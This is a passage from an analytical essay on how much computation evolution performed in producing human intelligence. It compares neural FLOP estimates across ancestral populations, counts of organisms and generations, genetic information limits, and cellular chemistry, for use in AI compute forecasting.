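The DNA of living people says little about populations more than two or three million years ago, because most of it has traced back to shared originals by then. Comparing species takes us somewhat further. In about 30% of the genome, either humans or chimpanzees are more closely related to gorillas than to each other. This happens when the human and chimpanzee copies fail to meet in a shared original before reaching the ancestor of all three species. At that point any two of the three copies are equally likely to meet first, and two of the three possible pairs give a family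 tree that doesn't match the species. If t is the number of generations between the gorilla split and the chimpanzee split, the mismatched share is

2/3 × e^(−t / 2N_e).

If 2 million years separated the splits and a generation lasted 20 years, t is 100,000 generations. A share of 30% then gives an effective size of about 60,000. That estimate would be larger if the splits were further apart.

The number of living animals was almost certainly higher than these figures. A head count includes the young and the old, who aren't reproducing. Some adults also have many more surviving offspring than others, which increases random genetic change and lowers the effective size.

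Population crashes matter even more, because lost variants don't return when the population recovers. Suppose a population has 100,000 members in nine generations out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth. The average head count is 90,100, but the effective size is the harmonic mean, about 9,200. An estimate of neural computation should use the average head count, because every living brain computes whether or not its owner's variants survive.

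In small animals, the effective population size can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals. The effective size of the common fruit fly is usually estimated at around a million, but there must be many billions of fruit flies. Long separation between groups can have the opposite effect, preserving variation and making a population look larger than it was.

For *Homo*, a standing population of 10^5 to 10^6 seems reasonable. That range is five to a hundred times the effective size and below the limit of 10^7 that Shulman and Bostrom use for the time before farming.

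### Whole populations of ancestors

Multiplying the 6 × 10^28 FLOP for the last 2 million years by 10^5 to 10^6 gives 6 × 10^33 to 6 × 10^34 FLOP. The other population sizes can't be estimated from genomes, so the rest of this table uses guesses based loosely on living species. For example, if there are a million species of nematode, the average species has a little under 10^15 members.

| Ancestors | Standing population | Total FLOP |
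|---|---|---|
| *Homo* | 10^5 to 10^6 | 6 × 10^33 to 6 × 10^34 |
| Apes and monkeys | 10^5 to 10^7 | 10^34 to 10^36 |
| Earlier mammals | 10^7 to 10^9 | 5 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^36 |
| Fish and early land vertebrates | 10^8 to 10^10 | 3 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^35 |
| Worm-like animals | 10^12 to 10^15 | 3 × 10^31 to 3 × 10^34 |
| All | | 7 × 10^34 to 7 × 10^36 |

Mammals, including humans, account for about 95% of the total in both the low and high estimates. *Homo* accounts for 9% of the low estimate, although it existed for only a third of a percent of the period. In a whole-biosphere count like Cotra's, tiny animals account for most of the computation, and all members of *Homo* who lived before farming together contribute less than a millionth of 10^41 FLOP.

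A different guess about worms could change this. If our worm-like ancestors had a population of 2 × 10^17, they would contribute as much as everything else in the table at the high end. That would be one for every 4,000 nematodes alive today. This seems too many for a single species, but it is hard to rule out for animals that left no fossils.

The roboticist Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, makes a similar count in units of energy. He divides our ancestry into seven stages, from single-celled organisms to hominids, and estimates each stage's population, generation time and energy use per organism. He acknowledges that his population figures are little more than guesses. Too small a population would lack genetic diversity, and too large a population would be implausible because each animal could reach only a limited number of mates.

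Winfield gives a total of about 8,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), but every entry in his table is ten times higher than its inputs imply. For example, 1,000 hominids using 8,500 kilojoules a day for 6 million years would use 19 exajoules, but the table lists 186. The corrected total is about 790 exajoules, nearly all of it used by animals. If the animals spent 5% of this energy on their nervous systems and got 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, as in the earlier energy estimate, they performed about 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

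This is 35 times lower than the bottom of the range above, mainly because his populations are small. He assumes only 10,000 mammals at a time, and his 1,000 hominids are a tenth or less of the effective population size estimated from human DNA, which must itself have been smaller than the actual head count.

### The case for leaving out other branches

The argument for counting only human ancestors rests on how genes are inherited. Natural selection makes some genetic variants in a population more common and others rarer. A mutation that improved a beetle's memory could spread only among beetles. However useful it was, it never entered the human genome, so the computation that went into testing it didn't directly help to build a human brain. This is presumably the reasoning behind the claim, in the LessWrong reply to Scott Alexander, that computation in individual worms has no bearing on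 how humans evolved.

Some human DNA came from outside the main human lineage. In *The Biological Overview Effect*, Lineweaver and Chopra trace that lineage back to single-celled archaea. They list as problems two assumptions behind such evolutionary trees: that species don't interbreed and that genes pass only from parents to offspring. Human ancestry has exceptions to both. Many living people have some Neanderthal DNA, and about 8% of the human genome comes from ancient viruses. But the viruses had no neurons and the Neanderthals were few, so counting them would add little to the total neural computation.

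Some arguments would narrow the count further. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* points out that the latest transitions in a lineage tend to be rare and not shared with other lineages. It dates human-like intelligence to only about 100,000 years ago. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil considers whether the important steps toward general intelligence came in the last few million years, but he is unsure. He is asking whether producing intelligence took unusual luck, not which animals to count.

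Ahuja and Schmidt put his cutoff at 10 million years. By the figures in the tables, our ancestral populations performed 9 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP in that time. It's hard to see how this could be all the computation needed to develop human intelligence. Apes already existed 10 million years ago, and an engineer starting from a few randomly connected neurons would have no ape brain to build on. The short count covers only the computation it took to turn an ape into a human, which is an easier problem than developing human intelligence from scratch.

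Even the full ancestral-population count could be higher than necessary. Cotra notes that a population's size depends on how many animals its habitat can support, and that nothing adjusts it to make the search for intelligence efficient. She thinks natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

### The case for counting them

Other animals shaped our ancestors without passing on any genes to them. When a predator learns to wait at a waterhole, its prey have reason to be more careful, which in turn favours smarter predators. Winfield describes evolution as an arms race in which organisms both adapt to their surroundings and change them, so he calls his count of ancestors a lower bound. He is comfortable leaving out lungfish and starfish, but finds it more controversial to leave out insects and plants, since people depend on both for food and many flowering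 plants depend on insects for pollination.

Ahuja and Schmidt face the same difficulty when they consider how detailed a simulated world would need to be. They suggest including whatever our ancestors could perceive, but then object that this would miss species such as microorganisms, which may have influenced human intelligence without becoming intelligent themselves.

These are good reasons to think that humans couldn't have evolved alone, but they don't show that we should count the computation of every animal that affected us. A lion is part of an antelope's environment, and an engineer simulating the antelope's evolution might replace the lion with a much simpler program that chases antelopes. The engineer would need the lion's full nervous system only if the antelope had to face an opponent that was also evolving.

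Many interactions may also have contributed nothing to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give the contest between parasites and immune systems as an example of effort an engineer could avoid. Other species may even have held our ancestors back. Mammals, for example, stayed mostly small while dinosaurs dominated the land, then became much larger and more varied after the extinction 66 million years ago.

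Another argument for the broad count is that we can identify the successful branch only in hindsight. Suppose a thousand branches each perform the same amount of computation and exactly one produces human-level intelligence. Counting that branch alone gives a thousandth of the total. But someone who had to try the branches one after another, without knowing which would succeed, would expect to go through about half of them. A lineage count could therefore underestimate the computation a search would need by a factor of 500, and even a whole-biosphere count would be too low if Earth was unusually lucky.

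How much weight this deserves depends on whether other branches could also have evolved human-level intelligence. Some got part of the way. In slides on observation selection effects, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. One explanation he considers is that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, in which case several branches might eventually have reached it and one of them could be enough. Another is that the last step, from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to ours, is hard. In that case, the number of branches close enough to make that step would matter more.

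We can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that only one branch reached our level. The Space Review summarises an argument by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij that some innovations that seem to have evolved only once may have evolved several times, but the other lineages that had them died out. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have outcompeted the others before they could develop the same innovation. Either could make our ancestors look more exceptional than they were.

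The argument from hindsight supports counting early worms, because nobody at the time could have told which of them would have descendants with large brains. It gives little reason to keep counting 10^21 nematodes up to the present. Their nervous systems have stayed tiny for hundreds of millions of years, and an engineer would have stopped that part of the search long ago.

Extra branches may also be worth less than their computation suggests. A comment on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to John Schulman (not Carl Shulman), argues that running N independent searches and selecting one is far less useful than running a single search for N times as long. The comment is about planets, but branches of the animal kingdom raise a similar question.

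Erdil's reply uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several unlikely steps in a row. If there are n steps and the overall chance of success is small, doubling the available time multiplies that chance by 2^n, or 1,024 for ten steps. So if the model applied to branches, a thousand of them would improve the chance of success about as much as letting one branch run for twice as long, but would take 500 times as much computation. Real branches share ancestors and compete with each other, so they aren't independent, and this is only a rough indication that the broad count is generous.

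### Rules in between

Counting each branch until it splits from ours gives the same total as the ancestral-population count, because the two branches were a single population before the split. The only difference is that species can keep interbreeding for a long time while they separate, so it is hard to say when to stop counting.

A more generous count would also include close relatives after they split from our lineage, as long as they could plausibly have taken our ancestors' place. If there were always a hundred such species, with populations and brains like those of our ancestors, the total would rise to between 7 × 10^36 and 7 × 10^38 FLOP. The number of species is a guess, but this rule addresses the argument from hindsight without including animals that were never likely to develop large brains.

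We could also count every mammal since the dinosaurs died out. Ray's estimates imply that living wild mammals have 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 neurons in total. If each neuron performs 10^4 FLOP/s, the human rate, and the total number of neurons has stayed the same for the last 66 million years, mammals have performed about 10^39 to 10^40 FLOP. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's total, given that it excludes worms.

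| What to count | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| A single line of ancestors | 2 × 10^29 |
| Ancestral populations, last 10 million years | 9 × 10^33 to 3 × 10^35 |
| Ancestral populations since the first neurons | 7 × 10^34 to 7 × 10^36 |
| The same, with a hundred related species | 7 × 10^36 to 7 × 10^38 |
| All mammals since the dinosaurs | 10^39 to 10^40 |
| All animals, using Cotra's figures | 10^41 |

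The last row is still the safest upper limit on the computation evolution needed. A figure between the third and fifth rows seems more reasonable as a best guess of how much computation contributed to human intelligence. The ancestral populations leave out competitors that probably mattered, and the full count includes an enormous number of worms that were probably irrelevant.

In principle, the best rule would be to count only the species that interacted with our ancestors, but it is very hard to apply. A million early humans spread over 10 million square kilometres of Africa would together perform 10^21 FLOP/s. At the average density for land, the soil in that area would contain 3 × 10^19 nematodes, which would perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s by Cotra's figures. Nematodes affect the soil, which affects the plants that feed the animals people hunt. Counting this as interaction would add 300 times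 the humans' own computation to the total, while a rule limited to direct encounters would exclude the nematodes.

*Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines*, a discussion on LessWrong, takes the broad view that evolution used far more computation to produce the human brain than a single brain contains. It acknowledges that deciding which parts of the Earth a simulation could leave out would be guesswork. Winfield is more pessimistic. He concludes that we can't know how much of the Earth's life was necessary for humans to evolve, because separating the effects of so many species on one another is almost certainly impossible. His upper bound, the energy that all photosynthesis has ever captured, is about seven billion times the corrected total for our ancestors.

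## Organisms, generations and genomes as other measures of evolutionary search

The FLOP performed by animals' nervous systems are only one measure of how much searching evolution did. An evolutionary algorithm, the computer version of natural selection, keeps a population of candidate designs, tests each one, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats. We could measure the size of such a search by the number of candidates, the number of rounds or the computation used in testing. In nature, these correspond to organisms, generations and, if we are interested in intelligence, neural activity.

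### Counting creatures

In his 2004 book *What is Thought?*, the physicist Eric Baum estimated how many creatures lived in the course of evolution leading to humans. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes his very rough estimate of 10^35, while Shulman and Bostrom give his range as 10^30 to 10^40.

Baum asked whether evolution could have found the human genome by brute force, meaning by trying every possible genome. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so 10^30 trials would cover all strings of about 100 bits, and 10^40 would cover only those of about 133 bits. Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long, so his conclusion that evolution did not use brute force holds even if his count of creatures is wrong by a factor of ten billion.

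He then imagines an algorithm that finds the best n-bit program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 trials, which evolution could have carried out. No such algorithm is known, but Palermo thinks hill climbing could do about as well if the result only had to be good rather than the best possible. Hill climbing makes a small change to a working design and keeps the change if it helps.

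Baum thinks evolution improved on ordinary hill climbing by producing reusable parts. One gene, for example, works roughly as an instruction to build an eye wherever it is active. Once animals had genes like this, a single mutation could move or enlarge a whole organ. A mutation in such an animal was more likely to be an improvement than a random change in one of its distant ancestors, but counting creatures gives both the same weight.

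Baum's range is wide enough to include microbes. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) alive today. If prokaryotes lived for a year on average, about 2 × 10^40 of them would have existed over 3.5 billion years.

For animals with neurons, we can use Cotra's nematodes and assume ten generations a year:

10^21 nematodes × 10 generations a year × 6 × 10^8 years = 6 × 10^30 lives.

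Dividing her total by this number gives the computation per life:

10^41 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^30 lives) ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP per life.

The estimated number of lives depends on the average worm's lifespan, counting worms that die young. An average of three days gives 7 × 10^31 lives, and an average of 15 years gives 4 × 10^28. Lifespan doesn't affect the total in FLOP or Ray's total in neuron-years.

### The cost of testing a candidate

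Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because testing a candidate probably means simulating its brain. They add that testing usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, while producing a new candidate takes little by comparison.

The difference is largest for big brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s, simulating a person's brain for thirty years takes about 10^24 FLOP, while a new human genome requires copying about three billion DNA letters. Counting lives would also give this person the same weight as a nematode, although simulating the person's brain would take tens of trillions of times as much computation.

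The case against counting neural computation is that hardly any of it affects the genome. Natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves, not on what its neurons did. If a worm can leave anywhere from 0 to 15 surviving offspring, there are 16 possible outcomes, so about 2 × 10^10 FLOP of neural activity yields at most four bits of information. Much of that information is noise, because many worms die through bad luck. If a worm learns where to find food, its offspring do not inherit the memory in their DNA.

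This is a strong objection to using FLOP to measure how much information evolution gained, but a weaker one to using FLOP to measure how much computation its search required. Evolution could test whether a nervous system would keep a worm alive only by running it, however little information that produced.

An engineer could learn more from the same run, for example by recording every mistake a candidate made and not just whether it survived. The figure of 2 × 10^10 FLOP per life is therefore more useful as a starting point for estimating the compute an engineer would need than as the estimate itself.

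### Early limits on what selection can add

Geneticists have tried to work out how much information natural selection can add to a genome in one generation. Choosing one of the four DNA letters takes two bits, so the human genome, with about 3 × 10^9 letters, can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes.

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, made an early estimate. He measured information by how unlikely a genetic change would be without selection, and found that the gain H, in bits per generation, is

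H = L_e ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × L_e.

Here L_e is the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses each generation while selection replaces one variant of a gene with a better one.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose one animal in a thousand carries a better variant, which then spreads to the whole population. Without selection, the chance of this would be one in a thousand, so selection has added log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. If each animal has one copy of the gene, the total load is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Kimura uses a load of 0.199 per generation, so the spread takes about 35 generations and adds about 0.29 bits in each.

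At this rate, he estimates that selection has added about 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian, which he dates to 500 million years ago. That total requires roughly one generation a year. Kimura repeated the estimate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961).

His figure for the load is the weak point because it depends on a hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and other genetic properties to keep the total load low, and on the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's assumption that one gene is replaced every 300 generations.

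In 1995, R. P. Worden argued for a similar limit based on how many offspring die. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives an example. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them go on to reproduce, selection has at most cut the possibilities by a factor of eight:

log2(16 ÷ 2) = 3 bits per generation.

Yudkowsky puts the figure for mammals at about one bit. Worden thinks any particular part of an animal typically gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation, because selection also acts on everything else.

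The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that some organisms face much stronger selection. A fish that lays a million eggs, of which two survive, would have a limit of about 19 bits. But the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of eggs, and most eggs probably die for reasons mostly unrelated to their genes.

Goetz makes a more basic objection in an online discussion. If n animals compete in pairs, there are n/2 results worth one bit each, so a thousand animals would provide 500 bits per generation. This is a fair count of the results, but many of them could be evidence about the same gene. Five hundred contests that all depend on eyesight would not provide 500 separate improvements to the genome.

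Yudkowsky also used Worden's limit to estimate how large a useful genome can be. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that he assumed removing each harmful mutation takes one death. About one DNA letter in 10^8 mutates per generation in mammals, so one bit of selection could protect only about 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes. A simulation later contradicted this bound, because in a sexual population one death can remove many harmful mutations at once.

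### Why sex makes a difference

In a simple model of this effect by the physicist David MacKay, each genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. MacKay found that a population gains at most about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination, in which offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes.

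Suppose G is 10^8 and each bit starts with an even chance of being good. The average animal has 5 × 10^7 good bits, with a standard deviation of √G ÷ 2, or 5,000. If only the better half of the population breeds, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 bits. Recombination then mixes the parents' genes and creates new variation for the next generation. Without it, the offspring are copies of their parents, and further gains soon depend on new mutations.

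Worden rejects MacKay's result because the effects of real genes do not simply add up. A mutation that sharpens an animal's eyesight may be useless until its brain can use the extra detail, or even harmful, since better eyes take energy to build. The model also assumes that the fitter half of the population always survives, with no role for luck. MacKay's figure is best read as what sexual reproduction makes possible under ideal conditions.

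Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit that doesn't require genes to add up. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, compared with evolution by mutation and chance alone. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C.

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures the variation in fitness, in bits. It is 1 if half the population has all the offspring, and 0 if everyone has the same chance of reproducing.

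Their example uses the textbook effective population size for humans, 10^4, and a small C of 0.03:

2 × 10^4 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

Over a million generations, this adds up to 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution accumulated information this fast, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier changes.

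Their limit is much higher than Kimura's and Worden's because it allows for very weak selection on many genes at once. If only the carriers of one variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, and the information gained is no more than C. Weaker selection may make the variant only slightly more likely to take over, but C is then so small that the information gained can be up to N times the total of C over all generations.

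They also simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad variant. Selection on each gene was so weak that it maintained only about 0.09 bits per gene, but it maintained 88 bits across all the genes, while C averaged about 0.001 per generation.

### The human line and its 750 megabytes

To compare these limits with our genome, we need the number of generations in our ancestry. The table uses the same stages that the previous section used for a single line of ancestors. The generation times are rough guesses.

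| Ancestors | Length of period (years) | Years per generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like animals | 10^8 | 0.1 | 10^9 |
| Fish and early land vertebrates | 3 × 10^8 | 1 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Earlier mammals | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^8 |
| Apes and monkeys | 3.8 × 10^7 | 10 | 4 × 10^6 |
| *Homo* | 2 × 10^6 | 20 | 10^5 |
| All | 6 × 10^8 | | 1.5 × 10^9 |

The monkeys and apes of the last 40 million years account for 97% of the neural computation along the line, but only about 0.3% of the generations. If search is measured in rounds of selection, with one round per generation, most of it happened in worms.

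The next table shows how many generations it would take to fill the entire human genome at each rate.

| Basis for the rate | Bits per generation | Generations to fill 750 megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Worden's limit for mammals, or MacKay without recombination | about 1 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 10^7 |
| MacKay with recombination | 3 × 10^4, falling as the genome improves | 2 × 10^5 |

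At the two slower rates, 1.5 × 10^9 generations would add between 50 and 180 megabytes, too little to fill the genome. This could still be enough, because much of the human genome seems to be close to random. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that selection detectably affects less than 15% of it, which could hold at most about 110 megabytes. Baum's 80 million bits are only 10 megabytes. At the two faster rates, our ancestors had far more generations than they needed to fill the genome, so its size is the tighter limit.

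The choice of rate matters more for recent evolution. If humans and chimpanzees separated 6 million years ago, our line has had about 300,000 generations since then. At one bit per generation, selection could have added only about 40 kilobytes, for the brain and everything else that makes us different from other apes. At 600 bits per generation, it could have added more than 20 megabytes. The slower rate would suggest that apes already had nearly all the genetic information needed for human intelligence. We can't tell from these calculations which rate is closer to the truth.

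Even if selection specified every letter of the human genome, 10^41 FLOP would amount to more than 10^31 FLOP per bit. Evolution looks very wasteful by this measure, partly because the total includes computation by many worms outside the human lineage.

### What a huge population can do

A large population finds rare mutations sooner. Suppose a useful mutation occurs in one birth in 10^8. In a population of 10^4, it appears about once in 10,000 generations. If it gives a 1% advantage, it has about a 2% chance of surviving its first few generations, when an accident can easily kill every carrier. The population would therefore need an average of 500,000 generations for the mutation to take hold. A nematode species with 10^15 members would produce ten million copies of the mutation in every generation.

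Large populations can also produce useful combinations of mutations. If each of two mutations is fatal without the other, both have to occur in the same birth, which happens once in 10^16 births. The nematodes would need about ten generations to produce the pair, but the smaller population would need 10^12, far more generations than there have been in the history of animals.

A third advantage is that selection can favor much smaller improvements. Chance mostly decides a variant's fate unless its advantage exceeds about one divided by the population size. An advantage of one in a million makes almost no difference among 10^4 animals but can matter among 10^15. This helps explain why the limit from Hledík and colleagues rises in proportion to N, since a larger population can refine many parts of the genome at once.

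But a larger population doesn't allow many more steps in sequence. A complex organ usually requires a long series of changes, each useful only after the earlier ones are in place. A new variant with a 1% advantage takes roughly 1,800 generations to spread from one animal to 10^8, by which point the next useful mutation is likely to appear among its carriers about once per generation. Having 10^15 animals instead of 10^8 does little to shorten this delay.

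An engineer rerunning evolution might therefore reduce the population long before reducing the number of generations. In a population of 10^8, the useful mutation in this example would still appear about once per generation. With worm-sized brains and Cotra's other figures, such a population would perform 10^28 FLOP over the whole period instead of 10^41, though larger brains would require more computation. The engineer would lose the rarest combinations of mutations and the smallest improvements, and nobody knows how far the evolution of intelligence depended on them.

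Which measure to use depends on the question:

| Unit | Size | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures of every kind | 10^30 to 10^40 | Could evolution have succeeded by trying every possible genome? |
| Nematode lives | 6 × 10^30 | How many small animals with neurons did evolution test? |
| Generations in the human line | 1.5 × 10^9 | How many rounds of selection could build on earlier ones? |
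| Neural computation | 10^41 FLOP | How much would it cost to test every animal by simulating its nervous system for its whole life? |
| Information added along the human line | 4 × 10^8 bits at Kimura's rate, up to the genome's capacity at faster rates | How much could selection have contributed to the human genome? |
| Capacity of the human genome | 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes | How much inherited information can human DNA hold? |

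## What a neural count leaves out: life before neurons and computation inside cells

Life had no neurons for most of its history. Crockford's *How much life has ever existed on Earth?* dates the first cells to at least 3.8 billion years ago, about 3 billion years before the first nervous systems. Those cells found food, avoided poisons and copied their genes, but estimates near 10^41 FLOP include none of this.

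Cotra left out the precursors of neurons and the DNA inside cells, although she acknowledges that simulating the DNA of early ancestors with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Adding the precursors would change the estimate little unless they include microbes. Adding the chemistry inside cells could raise it enormously, depending on what counts as computation.

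### Signalling without neurons

Neurons use parts that evolved before they did. They produce spikes by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Bacteria have ion channels too, including some that open in response to voltage. When *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, bumps into something, it produces an electrical spike that reverses the beating of its hairs so that it backs away. Choanoflagellates have no synapses, but they have several of the proteins that neurons use to build synapses and release neurotransmitters.

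The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can find food with a simple chemical circuit. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a new random direction. When the receptors on its surface are empty, they keep an enzyme active, which attaches phosphate to a small protein that then makes the cell tumble. When food molecules bind to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less often and swims longer in the same direction.

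Meanwhile, other enzymes slowly add chemical tags to the receptors or remove them until the tumbling rate returns to normal, so the tags are a record of the past few seconds. The cell tumbles less only while there is more food than a moment ago, which is enough to carry it towards the source.

A program could reproduce this behaviour with three variables: the activity of the receptors, the number of tags and the amount of phosphorylated protein. Updating them ten times a second, at ten operations per update, would take 100 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of Cotra's figure for a nematode, but there are about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes. If only one in a thousand performed 100 FLOP/s, the total would be:

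5 × 10^30 cells × 0.001 × 100 FLOP/s = 5 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

This is fifty thousand times Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all the world's nematodes. Prokaryotes would match her rate if they each performed, on average, only one operation every six days.

Placozoans, microscopic flat animals without neurons, use chemical signals to coordinate thousands of cells. A placozoan glides over algae on beating hairs and stops to digest them. Scattered cells, mostly near its edge, release a small peptide that stops the hairs. Adding this peptide to the water makes the animal pause even when there is no food. The peptide probably makes other cells release more of it, which would explain how a few cells can stop the whole animal. Early animals may have coordinated their cells this way before neurons evolved, although placozoans could also be descended from animals that had neurons and lost them.

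Including this kind of signalling changes the tally very little. If animals without neurons had performed computation at the same rate as later nervous systems for 200 million years, Cotra's total would rise by a third. It would rise by orders of magnitude only if we also counted microbes or the chemistry inside cells.

### Counting the letters in the world's DNA

Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, treat life as a parallel computer, with DNA as its storage and the rate of transcription (copying genes into RNA) as its processing speed. They multiplied the estimated number of cells in each group of organisms by an average genome size and got a total of 5.3 × 10^37 DNA letters, with an uncertainty of about two-thirds either way. Plants have 69% of the letters, prokaryotes 30%, and animals less than 1%.

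An enzyme that transcribes DNA moves along it at about 30 letters per second. If cells were transcribing all their DNA at that rate, they would perform

5.3 × 10^37 letters × 30 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second.

In their abstract, Landenmark and colleagues claim only that the true rate exceeds 10^24, because nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is in use at any moment. The two figures differ by fifteen orders of magnitude.

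The higher figure is physically impossible. Thirty letters per second is the speed of one enzyme, so multiplying it by the number of letters assumes that a separate enzyme is reading from each letter at once. Each enzyme covers a few dozen letters, so that many wouldn't fit. A calculation in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) shows that there wouldn't be enough energy for them either.

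### Protein synthesis as computation

Kempes and colleagues count a biological process as computation if it is reliable and repeatable, especially if it resembles a digital operation. Their main example is translation, in which a molecular machine called a ribosome joins amino acids into a protein in the order that a gene specifies. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each step selects one possibility out of 20. A version of the Landauer limit gives the least energy this can take:

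k × T × ln 20 = 1.24 × 10^-20 joules.

A ribosome uses 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, about 26 times the minimum. Copying a DNA letter takes 165 times its minimum of 5.74 × 10^-21 joules. Kempes and colleagues cite an estimate that synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum.

Even if transcription used only the minimum energy needed to select one of four letters, 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second would take 9 × 10^18 watts, more than fifty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

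Kempes and colleagues also estimate rates for the whole biosphere. Much of the world's life hardly grows, so for an extreme lower bound they assume that all cells grow as slowly as the slowest bacteria. Cells would then join 1.86 × 10^30 amino acids and copy 2.54 × 10^29 DNA letters every second. Faster growth would raise both figures, but the available energy limits the increase. Plants, algae and other carbon-fixing organisms capture about 3 × 10^14 watts in total, before using any of it themselves. If cells spent all of this on translation, they could join about 10^33 amino acids per second.

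A count of cells offers a separate check. Crockford and colleagues used estimates of how much carbon living things have fixed to calculate that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived. Nearly all were microbes, and each needed its own copy of a genome. If each genome had 3.2 million letters, the prokaryotic average that Landenmark and colleagues use, cells have copied 3 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 letters. The slow-growth rate from Kempes and colleagues, continued for 3.8 billion years, also gives 3 × 10^46.

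### Light in protein fibres

Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, reaches a far higher figure by assuming that cells can compute with light. Many of the protein fibres inside cells contain large networks of the amino acid tryptophan. A network can share the energy of one ultraviolet photon and release it much faster than a single molecule could, an effect called superradiance. Kurian takes the speed of this release as the speed of an elementary operation, which gives up to 10^13 operations per second for each bundle of fibres. He then counts the cells of all eukaryotes:

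4.65 × 10^17 g of carbon ÷ 10^-9 g per cell = 4.65 × 10^26 cells

4.65 × 10^26 cells × 100 fibres × 10^13 operations per second ≈ 5 × 10^41 operations per second.

Kurian rounds this down to 10^41 and gives a total of 10^60 operations over the Earth's history. His unrounded rate, continued for the Earth's age of about 4.5 billion years, gives only 7 × 10^58. Even this is too high, because nearly all of that carbon is in plants, and land plants appeared only about 470 million years ago. Counting only the time since then would lower the total by another factor of ten.

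Kurian presents his figure as a conjecture and an upper bound. His group's experiments detected superradiance at room temperature by measuring the light the fibres gave off, but this doesn't show that cells use it to process information. If each operation needs a new ultraviolet photon, 5 × 10^41 operations per second would take about two million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Kurian calculates that a human brain working this way could give off up to 100,000 watts, whereas a real brain uses about 20. His figure is therefore not a useful estimate of how much computation cells have done.

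For comparison, Kurian estimates that all animal neurons perform about 10^25 operations per second, the same as Cotra's rate. The agreement is partly luck, because he assumes that neurons make up 1% of animal mass and that each contains a billionth of a gram of carbon, which is far too much for a worm's neuron.

### Totals over the history of life

The table multiplies each rate by 3.8 billion years (1.2 × 10^17 seconds), except that it uses the age of the Earth for Kurian's rate and Cotra's own time period for hers.

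| Operation | Source | Operations per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a DNA letter, if all DNA were in use | Landenmark and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^56 |
| Joining an amino acid to a protein, with slow growth | Kempes and colleagues | 1.9 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^47 |
| Copying a DNA letter, with slow growth | Kempes and colleagues | 2.5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^46 |
| Copying a DNA letter, once per genome for every cell that has lived | Crockford, with an average genome size | | 3 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 |
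| Releasing light from protein fibres | Kurian | 5 × 10^41 | 7 × 10^58 |
| A FLOP in a nervous system | Cotra | 10^25 | 10^41 |

According to BioNumbers' *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun*, the early biosphere was 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less productive than the modern one. *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere* (Stüeken, 2025) dates the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis to about 3 billion years ago. Leaving out everything before then lowers the totals by about a fifth.

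If the low estimate of the carbon living things have ever fixed is right, multiplying today's rates by 3.8 billion years gives totals almost ten times too high. That error is small compared with the differences between the rows.

The total for amino acids is also larger than Erdil's energy-based ceiling of 10^45 FLOP. The two figures don't conflict, because joining an amino acid takes far less energy than he allows for a FLOP.

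### Why these operations are not FLOP

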